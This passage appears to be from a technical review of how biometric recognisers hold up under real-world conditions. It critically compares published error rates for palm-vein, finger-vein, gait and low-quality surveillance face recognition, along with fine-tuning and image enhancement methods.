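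Clean probes had another advantage. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a palm's gallery and probe clips may come from the same recording if both show the palm in the same condition. The gallery clips show clean palms, so only clean probes can share a recording with them. A warm, wet or dirty probe always comes from a new recording, for which the volunteer presented the hand again. Part of the increase in error may therefore come from the new presentation rather than the surface. A second recording of each clean palm would have made it possible to measure that part. The collection also has no repeat visits on later days.

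The EER of 0.26 per cent for clean hands is also imprecise, because it reflects only one or two errors among several hundred probes, all from 104 palms. By the 3/n rule, even a system that made no errors on 104 independent palms could still have trouble with nearly 3 per cent of palms in the wider population.

In the main test, the same people appear in training and testing, with their left hands in one and their right hands in the other. A person's hands share features such as skin thickness and body fat, which affect the picture. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 52 people for training and 52 others for testing, and averaged the results over five random divisions. The EERs, in per cent, were:

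| Recogniser | Clean | Warm | Wet | Dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNet | 4.68 | 9.55 | 8.10 | 22.27 |
| CAFace | 4.70 | 6.38 | 6.93 | 19.18 |
| NAN | 3.18 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 19.64 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 0.18 | 2.39 | 1.94 | 12.65 |

The new method kept its lead, but its EER on dirty palms rose from 9.56 to 12.65 per cent. The error rates of the three other methods rose more. Yan and colleagues attribute the higher errors to halving the training data. That explanation is doubtful, because both hands of each person were kept together in the split, so the 52 people in the new training set supplied 104 palms, almost as many as the 106 in the original. The number of people did halve, which may have reduced the variety of the data, but errors could also have risen because the test no longer included people seen in training. The 12.65 per cent figure is more relevant to a palm-vein reader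 whose users were not in its training data.

Warmth may also affect some groups more than others. Yan and colleagues compared groups by ten personal traits and found statistically significant differences on warm palms for two of them. The gap in EER between the best and worst groups was 1.65 percentage points for body water and 1.09 points for gender. They found no significant differences on clean palms. Water in tissue absorbs and scatters near-infrared light, so the body water result is plausible, but the groups were small and body water is related to gender.

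### Finger veins outdoors

CUP used its own lamps throughout and did not test sunlight, which also contains near-infrared light. *ICFVR 2017* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a finger-vein competition that included images from outdoor use. Its organisers at Peking University took the images from working systems that used the same type of scanner. One test set came from guided, supervised indoor use within a single week. A second came from unguided outdoor use over about two years. The final set also came from unguided use, and the organisers expected it to be the hardest. Each set held five images of each of 1,000 fingers.

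The winning program, from the company Shenzhen Maidi, had an EER of 0.035 per cent on the supervised indoor set, 0.437 per cent on the outdoor set and 0.483 per cent on the final one. Its error rose more than twelvefold from the first set to the second. The previous year's best results on the same sets were 0.77, 1.8 and 2.64 per cent, so better software had more than made up for the harder conditions.

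Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher error mainly to light and finger placement. Outdoor images were often too bright or too dark, or had stray light leaking in. Without instructions, people also shifted, rotated or bent their fingers in the scanner. The winning program corrected for both light and placement. However, the competition did not measure these causes separately. The outdoor set also covered a longer period, more seasons and a wider range of ages, so the twelvefold increase in error reflects the whole change from supervised to everyday use.

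Even that increase may be an underestimate. To remove wrongly labelled images, the organisers filtered the two unguided sets with a recognition program and then checked them by hand. Such a program can also discard correctly labelled images that are hard to match.

Failed comparisons also distort the outdoor results. Two programs had lower EERs than the winner on that set, at 0.311 and 0.341 per cent, but they failed to complete 36 and 42 per cent of the comparisons, and the organisers left these failures out of the error rates. The winner failed on only 63 of about 510,000. Some of the failures may have been crashes or timeouts unrelated to image quality. Zhang and colleagues proposed changing the calculation to account for failures.

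## Gait recognition from the laboratory to a supermarket

A vein reader needs a hand close to the sensor, but a camera can record a person's gait from across a room or, as in the BRIAR recordings, from hundreds of metres away. The operator then cannot control the viewing angle, the clothes or the pace. For many years researchers tested gait recognition mainly on laboratory recordings that fixed all three. Since 2021 they have also had two large collections from public places, so they can train a network in one setting and test it in another.

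### From video to embedding

*Gait Recognition in the Wild* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, in which software finds each person in the video and separates the body from the background. This produces a series of silhouettes, with the body in white and everything else in black. Most systems shrink each silhouette to 64 by 44 pixels. The silhouettes don't show the face or the colours of the clothes, but they still show the outlines of coats, skirts and bags.

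GaitSet, a widely used network from 2019, computes a map of features f_t from each silhouette and combines the maps by keeping the largest value at every position:

F = max over t of f_t.

The order of the frames doesn't affect this maximum, so GaitSet doesn't need a steady walking rhythm. It then cuts the combined map into horizontal strips, from head to feet, and describes each strip with a list of numbers. Together these lists form the embedding.

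Training compares three walking sequences at a time: a and p from the same person, and n from someone else. It minimises

max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m),

where D is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin, often 0.2. The network thus learns to ignore whatever varies among one person's sequences. If everyone in the training data keeps the same coat on, it has no reason to ignore coats.

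### Three collections

| Collection | People | Sequences | Cameras | Place | People for training / testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | 124 | 13,640 | 11 | Laboratory | 74 / 50 |
| Gait3D | 4,000 | 25,309 | 39 | Supermarket | 3,000 / 1,000 |
| GREW | 26,345 | 128,671 | 882 | Outdoor public areas | 20,000 / 6,000 |

For CASIA-B, released in 2006, volunteers walked a fixed path while cameras filmed them from 11 angles, 18 degrees apart. Each volunteer did some walks normally, some carrying a bag and some wearing a coat. The gallery holds only normal walks.

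Zheng, Liu and colleagues built the Gait3D dataset from a week of supermarket video in which shoppers stop, turn, change speed and disappear behind goods or other people (*Gait Recognition in the Wild with Dense 3D Representations and A Benchmark*, 2022). Guo and colleagues built the GREW dataset from one day of video in July 2020.

These two collections may be easier than the laboratory in one respect, because few people change clothes within a day. Zheng and colleagues linked each shopper's appearances on different cameras using re-identification software, which relies heavily on clothing, and then had people remove its mistakes. A customer who came back in different clothes could therefore appear in the data as two people.

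On GREW, Guo and colleagues' network, SPOSGait, recognised 79.5 per cent of probes showing a person with a handbag, but only 62.3 per cent of those showing a person carrying nothing. On CASIA-B, by contrast, a bag lowers accuracy. The likely reason is that people in GREW carry the same bag all day, which helps to identify them, whereas the gallery pictures in CASIA-B show people without bags, so a bag in the probe only changes their outline. High accuracy on GREW may therefore depend partly on people's belongings.

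### One network trained in one place and tested in another

Zheng and colleagues trained GaitSet on one collection and tested it on another without further training. The last column gives its accuracy when it was trained and tested on the same collection.

| Training data | Test data | Rank-1 accuracy (%) | Same-collection accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | Gait3D | 6.9 | 36.7 or 42.6 |
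| GREW | Gait3D | 16.5 | 36.7 or 42.6 |
| Gait3D | CASIA-B | 66.7 | 87.1 |
| Gait3D | GREW | 43.9 | 46.3 |

The two Gait3D figures are for small and large silhouettes, and Zheng and colleagues do not say which size they used in the transfer tests. The 87.1 per cent is the average over the three walking conditions in a test that Fan, Liang and colleagues (2022) report in *OpenGait*. The 46.3 per cent comes from Guo and colleagues.

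Training on CASIA-B instead of Gait3D's supermarket data lowered accuracy on Gait3D by about 30 to 36 percentage points, with the same network and test people. GaitSet missed 93 per cent of probes after training on CASIA-B, and the change of training data accounts for only about a third of those misses. Gait3D is also hard in itself, since GaitSet missed more than half of the probes even when trained on it.

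Comparing 6.9 with 66.7 per cent directly exaggerates the difference between the two directions. CASIA-B has 50 test people and Gait3D has 1,000, so a random guess is right about 2 per cent of the time on CASIA-B and 0.1 per cent on Gait3D. When GaitSet was trained on the supermarket data and tested on the laboratory data, it kept about 77 per cent of the accuracy it had when trained and tested on the same collection. In the other direction, it kept between 16 and 19 per cent. The difference is still large, but it has at least two possible causes, because Gait3D has both more varied recordings and about 40 times as many training people.

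OU-LP, a second laboratory collection, covers about 4,000 people but used only two cameras. After training on it, GaitSet reached 6.1 per cent on Gait3D, no better than after training on CASIA-B, with 74 people filmed from 11 angles. With 1,000 probes, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The variety in CASIA-B seems to have made up for its much smaller number of people, although that variety includes bags and coats as well as viewpoints.

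### Between the supermarket and the street

GaitSet scored 43.9 per cent when trained on Gait3D and tested on GREW, but only 16.5 per cent when trained on GREW and tested on Gait3D. Zheng and colleagues conclude that networks trained on Gait3D generalise better, even though its training set has 3,000 people and GREW's has 20,000.

However, the 43.9 per cent comes from an easier test than GREW's official one. The official test labels were not public, so Zheng and colleagues tested on 1,000 people from the training set, with about four gallery sequences each. The official test has 6,000 people, with two gallery sequences each. As with thermal faces, gallery size matters. SPOSGait's accuracy on GREW fell from 83.2 per cent with 1,000 test people to 74.8 per cent with 6,000. GaitSet's 43.9 per cent is therefore not nearly as good a result as same-collection training gives, although it appears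 beside 46.3 in the table.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Generalized Gait Recognition*, ran similar tests with two newer networks and the official GREW split. They also included OU-MVLP, a laboratory collection of 10,307 people filmed from 14 angles. Rank-1 accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training data | GaitBase on Gait3D | DeepGaitV2 on Gait3D | GaitBase on GREW | DeepGaitV2 on GREW |
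|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | 15.3 | 15.2 | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| OU-MVLP | 19.2 | 25.2 | 23.2 | 32.6 |
| Gait3D | 63.1 | 76.6 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| GREW | 27.1 | 32.4 | 58.2 | 75.3 |

With either network, the gap between the two directions shrinks to about three points. DeepGaitV2 is much stronger than GaitSet, yet it scored only 35.2 per cent on GREW, below GaitSet's 43.9, which confirms that the sampled test was much easier. DeepGaitV2 still lost more than half of its accuracy in both directions when the place changed, although both collections show ordinary people going about their day.

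Gait3D and GREW can be compared more fairly as training data by testing on a third dataset, because the test is then the same for both. DeepGaitV2 reached 44.7 per cent on OU-MVLP after training on Gait3D and 36.6 per cent after training on GREW. On CASIA-B, it reached 54.0 and 52.0 per cent respectively. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition*, found a wider gap on SUSTech1K, a staged outdoor dataset of 1,050 people. Their network reached 50.5 per cent after training on Gait3D and 29.4 per cent after training on GREW. These results support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion better than the figure they based it on does.

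More varied viewpoints of each person could explain Gait3D's advantage. GREW's 882 cameras add little of this variety if each person passes only a few of them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GREW offers fewer perspectives than laboratory data, and that splitting very long recordings left some sequences of the same person much alike. The number of people still matters within a dataset, since SPOSGait's accuracy on GREW rose from 32.6 to 74.8 per cent when the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 people.

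Laboratory training data also worked better than its reputation suggests. When tested on GREW, DeepGaitV2 trained on OU-MVLP came within three points of the version trained on Gait3D. On CASIA-B it reached 69.7 per cent, well ahead of both versions trained on real-world data. How closely a dataset resembles the place of use seems to matter more than whether it was staged.

Combining training datasets helped only a little. When Zhou and colleagues trained DeepGaitV2 on CASIA-B and OU-MVLP as well as GREW, its accuracy on Gait3D rose from 32.4 to 35.1 per cent. The gain of nearly 10 points they describe is relative to training on OU-MVLP alone.

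### Viewpoint, occlusion, speed and silhouette quality

Viewpoint, amount of occlusion, walking speed and silhouette quality all differ between CASIA-B and Gait3D, so GaitSet's transfer results cannot show how much each one affected recognition. Other experiments provide some evidence on three of these.

CASIA-B's original silhouettes come from background subtraction, an old method that compares each frame with the empty scene. Fan and colleagues also tested a version of the same walks with newly extracted silhouettes. When GaitSet was trained and tested on the same version, its average accuracy was 87.1 per cent with the original silhouettes and 83.9 per cent with the new ones, a modest difference. Training one network on each version and testing both on Gait3D would measure how the change in silhouettes affects transfer.

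Very poor silhouettes do much more harm. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepGaitV2's accuracy on SUSTech1K was 83.5 per cent for normal walking, 81.1 per cent with occlusion, 46.3 per cent with changed clothing and 27.3 per cent at night. *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the night-time failure mainly to poor image quality in low light. Occlusion may have a larger effect in a supermarket, where shelves can hide someone's legs for most of a recording.

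Zheng and colleagues found that several networks that use the order of frames did worse than GaitSet on Gait3D, and attributed this to the shoppers' irregular pace. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepGaitV2 also uses frame order and is about twice as accurate as GaitSet there. None of these tests isolates the effect of viewpoint. One way to isolate it would be to train on the same CASIA-B walks with some of the 11 cameras left out, then test on Gait3D. The head-pose experiments with artificial faces used a similar design.

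### Different winners indoors and outdoors

Which network scores highest also depends on the collection. Fan and colleagues rebuilt earlier gait networks in a shared code base, OpenGait, and compared them. The table combines their measurements with published ones. All figures are rank-1 accuracy in per cent for networks trained and tested on the same collection, and the CASIA-B column averages the three walking conditions.

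| Network | CASIA-B | GREW | Gait3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaitSet | 87.1 | 48.4 | 36.7 |
| GaitPart | 88.5 | 47.6 | 28.2 |
| GaitGL | 91.9 | 47.3 | 29.7 |
| CSTL | 93.5 | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| GaitBase | 89.7 | 60.1 | 64.6 |

CSTL was the best of the five on CASIA-B and by far the worst on Gait3D. It was second on GREW, so its rank differed even between the two real-world collections. Some gaps on GREW are too small to support a ranking because scores vary with the implementation. Guo and colleagues, for example, measured 50.8 per cent for GaitGL with their own.

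Fan and colleagues then removed individual components from the networks. GaitPart processes horizontal bands of the body separately to pick up local detail. Replacing this step with ordinary convolution lowered its accuracy on CASIA-B by 0.6 to 3.1 points, depending on the walking condition, but raised it on Gait3D from 29.2 to 36.2 per cent. They suggest that dividing the body into bands lowers accuracy when the silhouettes are poor, which is plausible but untested. Removing a similar component from GaitGL raised its accuracy on Gait3D by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 probes.

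GaitBase, their own design, is a plain network with a stronger backbone, the part that extracts features. During training they randomly flip, rotate, distort or partly erase the silhouettes. These changes raised accuracy by 9.9 points on the supermarket dataset Gait3D and 2.4 on GREW, but lowered it by 0.8 on the laboratory dataset OU-MVLP, so a developer who tested only in the laboratory might have dropped them.

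### Results from 2025 and 2026

Accuracy on Gait3D has more than doubled since GaitSet. The highest figure in Lin and colleagues' comparison, from November 2026, is 85.6 per cent, achieved by MultiGait++, a 2025 network, using a map of the body parts and silhouettes with an estimated skeleton drawn inside them. With the same map and plain silhouettes, MultiGait++ had already reached 85.4 per cent, a difference of two probes in 1,000. On GREW, the highest figure they list is 85.8 per cent, from SkeletonGait++, a 2024 network that combines silhouettes and skeletons. Networks that use silhouettes alone are somewhat less accurate. The diffusion-model paper reports 78.3 per cent on Gait3D and 81.2 per cent on GREW, and Wang and colleagues report 76.7 and 81.0.

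Accuracy has improved much less when a network is trained on one dataset and tested on another. Wang and colleagues' network reached 36.9 per cent when trained on Gait3D and tested on GREW, and 34.6 per cent in the other direction, only 1.4 and 2.0 points above their baseline. Lin and colleagues did not include GREW in their transfer tests. Their full system, DPAGait, scored 81.6 per cent on Gait3D when trained on the same dataset, but 28.8 per cent when trained on CCPG, which covers 200 people who change clothes, and 26.3 per cent when trained on SUSTech1K.

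Adding estimates of body pose may help more. In *MHRGait* (2026), DeepGaitV2 trained on CCPG scored 38.4 per cent on SUSTech1K from silhouettes alone and 66.5 per cent with pose data added. On the version of CASIA-B with new silhouettes, adding pose data raised its accuracy from 64.0 to 76.9 per cent. Both test collections are staged, so the gain may not be as large in a supermarket, where shelves and other shoppers also make pose harder to estimate.

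## Fine-tuning on real surveillance images

Gait networks were about half as accurate on the street as in the supermarket. One remedy is to fine-tune a network, which means training it further on pictures from the kind of camera it will be used with. In face recognition, the network has usually been trained on millions of web photographs, and the additional pictures show faces about 20 pixels high. Fine-tuning improves accuracy on poor pictures, but the gain on the most widely used test has been only about one to three and a half percentage points, and some methods eliminate much of the network's accuracy on good photographs.

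### Full fine-tuning and low-rank updates

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. Large face recognition networks have 100 million to 200 million weights, while labelled collections of poor-quality face images cover few people. Training adjusts the weights to separate the people in the new images, without measuring accuracy on good photographs. Weights that respond to fine detail such as skin texture can therefore change without raising the training error, because the poor images contain no such detail. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier ability catastrophic forgetting.

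*PETALface* (Narayan, Nair and colleagues, 2024) attributes the forgetting to very large weight changes at the start of fine-tuning. One likely source is the layer that assigns each training picture to a person. New people need a new layer, which starts with random values. Its early errors are large, and training corrects them partly by changing weights deeper in the network that were already useful.

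An adapter is a small trainable component added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. The best-known kind is a low-rank update. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, the tuned layer instead uses

W + BA,

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is small, often 8. For a layer with m = n = 1,024, W has 1,048,576 weights, but B and A together have only 16,384. In the product BAx, A condenses the input to r numbers, and B turns these into a correction to the layer's output. B starts at zero, so the tuned network begins as an exact copy of the original.

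A low-rank update can still harm accuracy on good photographs, because it changes the output for them too, and confining the correction to r directions does not limit its size. However, W stays unchanged, so removing BA restores the original network exactly. Mixing good photographs into the training data is another way to limit forgetting, much as mixed-surface training kept errors low on clean palms.

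### TinyFace and SurvFace

Most studies of poor-quality faces use TinyFace, from Cheng, Zhu and Gong's *Low-Resolution Face Recognition* (2018). It contains 169,403 faces from social-media photographs, none larger than 32 by 32 pixels and on average 20 pixels high. Only 15,975 of them have identity labels, covering 5,139 people. The training set has 7,804 pictures of half of these people, about three each. The test uses 3,728 pictures of the other half as probes, and the gallery holds 4,443 more pictures of the same people and 153,428 unlabelled faces.

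TinyFace consists of snapshots that people shared online, although later papers often call it a surveillance test. Its gallery pictures are as small as its probes, so it does not test the common police task of comparing a poor picture with a sharp custody photograph.

*Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (Cheng, Zhu and Gong, 2018) describes SurvFace, a collection of 463,507 faces of 15,573 people taken from surveillance camera images. The faces come from 17 datasets that other researchers built for following people from camera to camera, and they average 24 pixels high and 20 wide. The extraction software found a face in only 53 per cent of the source pictures, so SurvFace leaves out many of the hardest cases. One of the 17 datasets supplies 69 per cent of the faces, so the collection is less varied than the number of sources suggests.

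The main SurvFace test imitates a watchlist. It enrols 3,000 people and searches the list for a match to each of 182,323 probe pictures, most of which show people who are not enrolled. The score is the share of enrolled people's probes that the software matches correctly when the threshold is set so that a stated share of searches for people who are not enrolled returns a false match.

Both collections put different people in the training and test sets. But SurvFace was split without regard to where the images came from, so the same cameras and sites can appear in both sets. A network fine-tuned on the training set may therefore learn the blur, compression and lighting of the cameras that recorded the test images.

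### Before and after tuning on TinyFace

Narayan and colleagues' method, PETALface, puts two low-rank updates in each adapted layer. An image-quality program gives every picture a score q, and the layer's output is

W x + α W₁ x + (1 − α) W₂ x, with α = 0.5 + (q − t),

where W₁ and W₂ are the two updates and t is a quality threshold calculated from the tuning data. Sharper pictures thus rely more on the first update and poorer ones on the second. Narayan and Patel (2026), in *FaceMoE*, take a different approach. They replace one component in each block of a transformer with three parallel versions, called experts, and a small router chooses two of them for each patch of the face.

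Both papers start from networks trained on WebFace4M, a set of about four million web photographs of some 205,000 people. The table shows rank-1 accuracy on TinyFace and the TAR at an FAR of 0.01 per cent on IJB-C, a collection of web pictures that vary in quality but are mostly much better than TinyFace's. ArcFace and CosFace are formulas for the error that training minimises.

| Network | Tuning on TinyFace | TinyFace rank-1 (%) | IJB-C TAR (%) |
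|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, ArcFace | None | 73.31 | 96.66 |
| Swin-B, ArcFace | Full | 71.11 | 76.10 |
| Swin-B, ArcFace | Single low-rank update | 75.64 | 95.28 |
| Swin-B, ArcFace | PETALface | 75.72 | 95.27 |
| Swin-B, CosFace | None | 72.74 | 96.79 |
| Swin-B, CosFace | FaceMoE | 76.18 | 95.28 |
| ViT-B, CosFace | None | 73.57 | 96.87 |
| ViT-B, CosFace | FaceMoE | 75.85 | 92.08 |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the low-quality faces by two points and raised false rejects on IJB-C from 3.3 to 23.9 per cent. Low-rank updates gained more than two points on TinyFace and lost only 1.4 on IJB-C. PETALface's second update added only 0.08 points over a single update on TinyFace, or three of the 3,728 probes. TinyFace may be a poor test of the second update because its gallery and probe images are equally low in quality.

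With FaceMoE, false rejects on IJB-C rose from 3.1 to 7.9 per cent for the ViT-B network. The loss of accuracy was smaller for Swin-B. These results qualify Narayan and Patel's statement that FaceMoE preserves the original network's accuracy.

FaceMoE also casts doubt on the idea that full fine-tuning must fail, because its final stage updates the whole network. Narayan and Patel first train only the last layer and then the rest at a lower learning rate, which avoids the disruption that a randomly initialised last layer would cause. When they removed the experts and the router, TinyFace accuracy was still 75.10 per cent. If that version followed the same two-stage schedule, the schedule accounts for about two-thirds of FaceMoE's gain of 3.4 points.

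The third study keeps the base network frozen. Dilaver and Riggan (2026), in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints*, add a low-rank adapter that lets patches of the face exchange information, on the reasoning that blur and shadow damage some parts of a face more than others. It trains about 200,000 weights in a network of 116 million. These are the scores on poor faces, with 30 per cent of searches for strangers returning a false match on SurvFace:

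| Tuning | TinyFace rank-1 (%) | SurvFace, enrolled people found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.80 | 10.71 |
| Full | 75.10 | 10.56 |
| Adapters | 75.99 | 14.21 |

Full fine-tuning was less destructive here than in Narayan and colleagues' experiment, but it barely helped with poor-quality face images, and accuracy on the frontal-to-profile pairs of CFP-FP was only 94.3 per cent afterwards. With adapters it was 98.7 per cent, or 99.1 per cent when a quality score reduced their influence on good images.

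Dilaver and Riggan switch this quality control off for TinyFace and SurvFace, where nearly all pictures are poor, so their best scores on good and poor pictures come from different settings. Using the control everywhere would probably change the scores on poor pictures little, since it leaves the adapters almost fully active on them. Comparing a sharp custody photograph with a blurred probe is a greater risk. The adapters would alter one embedding much more than the other, which could push the embeddings of two pictures of the same person apart. Neither TinyFace nor SurvFace tests that situation.

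### Tuning on BRIAR and testing elsewhere

BRIAR pairs sharp gallery pictures with poor outdoor probes. Narayan and colleagues fine-tuned networks on its training set of 577 people and tested them on other BRIAR volunteers. Without further tuning, they also tested the networks on IJB-S, a separate collection of surveillance videos of 202 people. Narayan and Patel repeated both tests with FaceMoE. For IJB-S, the table gives rank-1 accuracy and the share of enrolled people found when 1 per cent of searches for people who are not enrolled return a match.

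| Network | BRIAR TAR at FAR 0.01% (%) | BRIAR TAR at FAR 1% (%) | IJB-S rank-1 (%) | IJB-S found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untuned | 22.55 | 52.20 | 33.62 | 3.67 |
| Swin-B, untuned | 33.77 | 61.17 | 22.52 | 2.11 |
| Swin-B, full tuning | 11.62 | 58.66 | 16.44 | 1.72 |
| PETALface | 35.12 | 75.43 | 38.32 | 12.25 |
| FaceMoE | 42.36 | 81.27 | 44.81 | 14.85 |
| PETALface, 12 million web photographs | 44.29 | 81.86 | 42.30 | 15.28 |

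The IJB-S columns are the best evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model something general about low-quality images, because the people, cameras and sites were all new to the model. After tuning with PETALface, Swin-B found almost six times as many enrolled people as it did untuned. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, however. PETALface's rank-1 accuracy was 15.8 points above that of untuned Swin-B but only 4.7 points above that of untuned ResNet-50, an older design that did better than untuned Swin-B on these videos.

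On BRIAR, PETALface gained 14.3 points at an FAR of 1 per cent but only 1.4 points at 0.01 per cent, the range that matters for a large watchlist. Starting from 12 million web photographs instead of four million added another 9.2 points at the stricter setting, so more ordinary photographs helped more there than the surveillance pictures did, at least for this method. On TinyFace, a transformer called KP-RPE, which uses the positions of facial landmarks, reached 75.80 per cent without fine-tuning, about the same as the tuned networks.

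### The gap that remains

Among these studies, the highest TinyFace score after tuning is 76.7 per cent, from PETALface with the larger set of web photographs. The same network reached 99.8 per cent on LFW, but LFW tests only whether two pictures match. MegaFace is a fairer comparison because, like TinyFace, it measures rank-1 accuracy, though with better web photographs and a million strangers in the gallery. The best MegaFace result had reached 99.8 per cent by 2018, according to Cheng and colleagues. Poor pictures thus still lower accuracy by about 23 points, even with a much smaller gallery. Tuning the first Swin-B network with PETALface raised its TinyFace score by 2.4 points, about a tenth of its gap to 99.8 per cent.

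The gap is wider in verification. At an FAR of 0.01 per cent, the best TAR on BRIAR after fine-tuning is 44.3 per cent, compared with 96.9 per cent on IJB-C. Image quality, pose and weather all contribute to this 53-point difference. On SurvFace, searches returned a correct match for 14 per cent of pictures of enrolled people and a false match for 30 per cent of pictures of strangers, which makes such a system unusable for automatic alerts.

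Much of the error that remains after fine-tuning probably comes from missing detail in the images. Narayan and Patel tested FaceMoE on high-quality photographs they had shrunk. It judged 94.8 per cent of CFP-FP pairs correctly at 32 by 32 pixels, but only 80.9 per cent at 16 by 16. Guessing would give 50 per cent. These photographs had no motion blur or compression damage from a surveillance camera, so faces of the same size in real surveillance images should be even harder to recognise.

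### Enhancing the picture instead

An operator can also leave the recogniser unchanged and use an enhancement network to sharpen each face before recognition. Early results were discouraging. In the TinyFace experiments of Cheng and colleagues, three enhancement methods lowered the rank-1 accuracy of the recogniser CentreFace from 32.1 per cent to between 26.0 and 29.4 per cent. *Cross-Resolution Learning for Face Recognition* (2019) reports that another method also reduced accuracy on both TinyFace and SurvFace. Many different sharp faces could have produced the same blurred image, so the network may add details that do not belong to the person pictured.

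In *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tested whether tuning the enhancement network helps recognition. They recorded 223 people indoors with a ceiling-mounted security camera and photographed them separately under controlled conditions. The test set has 1,581 poor-quality pictures of 130 people. The team enhanced these pictures with four models, then compared each model's results with the sharp photographs using the same recogniser, an older network that they did not tune.

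The team tested each model in three versions. The first was the published model. The second was tuned to undo blur, noise and compression that the team had added to sharp photographs from the collection. The third was tuned on real pictures from the camera. Without any enhancement, rank-1 accuracy was 62.60 per cent.

| Enhancement model | As published (%) | Tuned on artificial damage (%) | Tuned on real poor pictures (%) |
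|---|---|---|---|
| TSD-SR | 64.45 | 70.08 | 33.33 |
| PiSA-SR | 64.77 | 67.81 | 3.23 |
| RestoreFormer++ | 59.46 | 67.49 | 62.75 |
| CodeFormer | 57.69 | 59.20 | 40.20 |

Fine-tuning on artificially degraded images improved every model, and three of the four then beat the result without enhancement, with TSD-SR ahead by 7.5 points. After fine-tuning on real images, only RestoreFormer++ matched the result without enhancement, and its lead of 0.15 points amounts to about two images. The other three made recognition much worse, and with PiSA-SR the recogniser did little better than chance.

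### Why the real pictures did harm

Das and colleagues point out that the real pictures have no matching sharp version. An enhancement network usually learns by comparing its output with a target, pixel by pixel. If the poor picture is a damaged copy of the target, any difference between them is damage that the network should repair. A separately taken photograph also differs in head angle, expression and light, and the network cannot predict those differences from the poor picture. When training minimises the squared difference, the best output is the average of all the targets that might go with the input:

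f(x) = E[y | x],

where x is the poor picture and y the sharp one. An average over different poses and expressions is a smooth face with few individual features. This explanation fits the results, since all four models did worse with real pictures than with artificial damage. But the paper does not describe which sharp photograph served as the target for each poor one, so the explanation remains a strong suspicion.

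The small number of people in the dataset is a weaker explanation, because fine-tuning on artificially degraded images used the same people and succeeded. It also started from only 2,186 sharp photographs, compared with 14,081 real low-quality images.

The same models improved recognition of the same real pictures after training on artificial damage, which counts against Das and colleagues' other suggestion, that current models cannot cope with uncontrolled damage. The choice of model does affect how much fine-tuning on real images harms recognition. PiSA-SR and TSD-SR, which fell furthest, build on general image generators. RestoreFormer++ and CodeFormer draw on stored examples of facial detail, which may keep their output closer to a plausible face. This explanation is only a guess, because there are only two models of each kind and CodeFormer still scored 22 points lower than no enhancement.

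The collection would allow a direct test of the first explanation, because 130 of its people have 15 to 25 sharp photographs each. Researchers could artificially degrade one photograph of a person and use another of the same person as the target. If accuracy collapsed again, mismatched targets would be the cause. A zoom lens and an ordinary lens at the same spot, as in GaitFace, could also provide real poor-quality pictures paired with nearly matching sharp ones, if both recorded at the same moment.

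The 7.5-point gain in the successful half of the experiment may overstate the benefit for people outside the training set. Das and colleagues write that they kept the people in training and test apart, but their counts suggest otherwise. The training pictures fill 223 folders, which is the number of people in the whole collection, while the test covers 130 people. If each folder holds one person, everyone in the test also appeared in training, and the model could have learned to redraw those particular faces. The overlap cannot explain why the real pictures did harm, since training on the test people should have helped there too.

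None of this is evidence against fine-tuning a recogniser on real low-quality images, because a recogniser learns from identity labels and doesn't need a sharp version of each image as a target. That is why PETALface could use BRIAR's outdoor clips.

### Artificial damage that misleads

Degrading images artificially solves the problem of missing targets, but only if the degradation resembles that caused by real cameras. Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland examined this in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026). They shrank the WebFace4M photographs to a chosen size, enlarged them back to 112 pixels and used them to train EdgeFace-S, a compact recogniser for small devices. They tested it on artificially shrunk pairs from LFW and two similar collections, and on the real small faces in TinyFace.

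The TinyFace columns give mean average precision, which is 100 when all gallery pictures of the right person rank ahead of everyone else's. The columns differ in the software that aligned the faces.

| Training faces shrunk to | Artificial tests, accuracy (%) | TinyFace, first aligner | TinyFace, second aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shrunk | 78.85 | 52.55 | 47.24 |
| 56 pixels | 80.25 | 54.68 | 49.31 |
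| 28 pixels | 80.74 | 49.31 | 48.51 |

A developer with only the artificial tests would have chosen 28 pixels, but on real faces 56 pixels did better with either aligner. Luevano and colleagues stress that the 28-pixel setting did worse than the network trained on unshrunk pictures, but that happened only with the first aligner. With the second, the 28-pixel setting did better than that network by 1.3 points. The safer conclusion is that the artificial tests led to the wrong setting, and that the size of the mistake depends on how software prepares the faces.

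The result seems odd, because TinyFace pictures average 20 pixels in height, closer to 28 than to 56. Luevano and colleagues think simple shrinking doesn't reproduce the blur, noise and compression of real pictures. A version they trained on faces with all three added scored 53.74 with the first aligner, below the 56-pixel setting. But that version also took smaller pictures as input, so the comparison doesn't show whether more realistic damage helps. Cheng and colleagues had already found artificial tests too easy. CentreFace put the right person among its top 20 candidates for 63.4 per cent of artificially shrunk faces but only 44.5 per cent of real small ones.

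Enhancement did worse in the Idiap study than in the one by Das and colleagues. Without enhancement, a larger version of EdgeFace ranked the right person first for 71.1 per cent of TinyFace probes. An enhancement network trained on artificially degraded images lowered this to 52.2 per cent, and joint training with a second added network raised it only to 64.0 per cent. A strong recogniser may already extract the identifying information in a small face, whereas the older one used by Das and colleagues left more room for improvement. The probable overlap of people in the CVBL-CCTV-Face test could also explain some of the difference.

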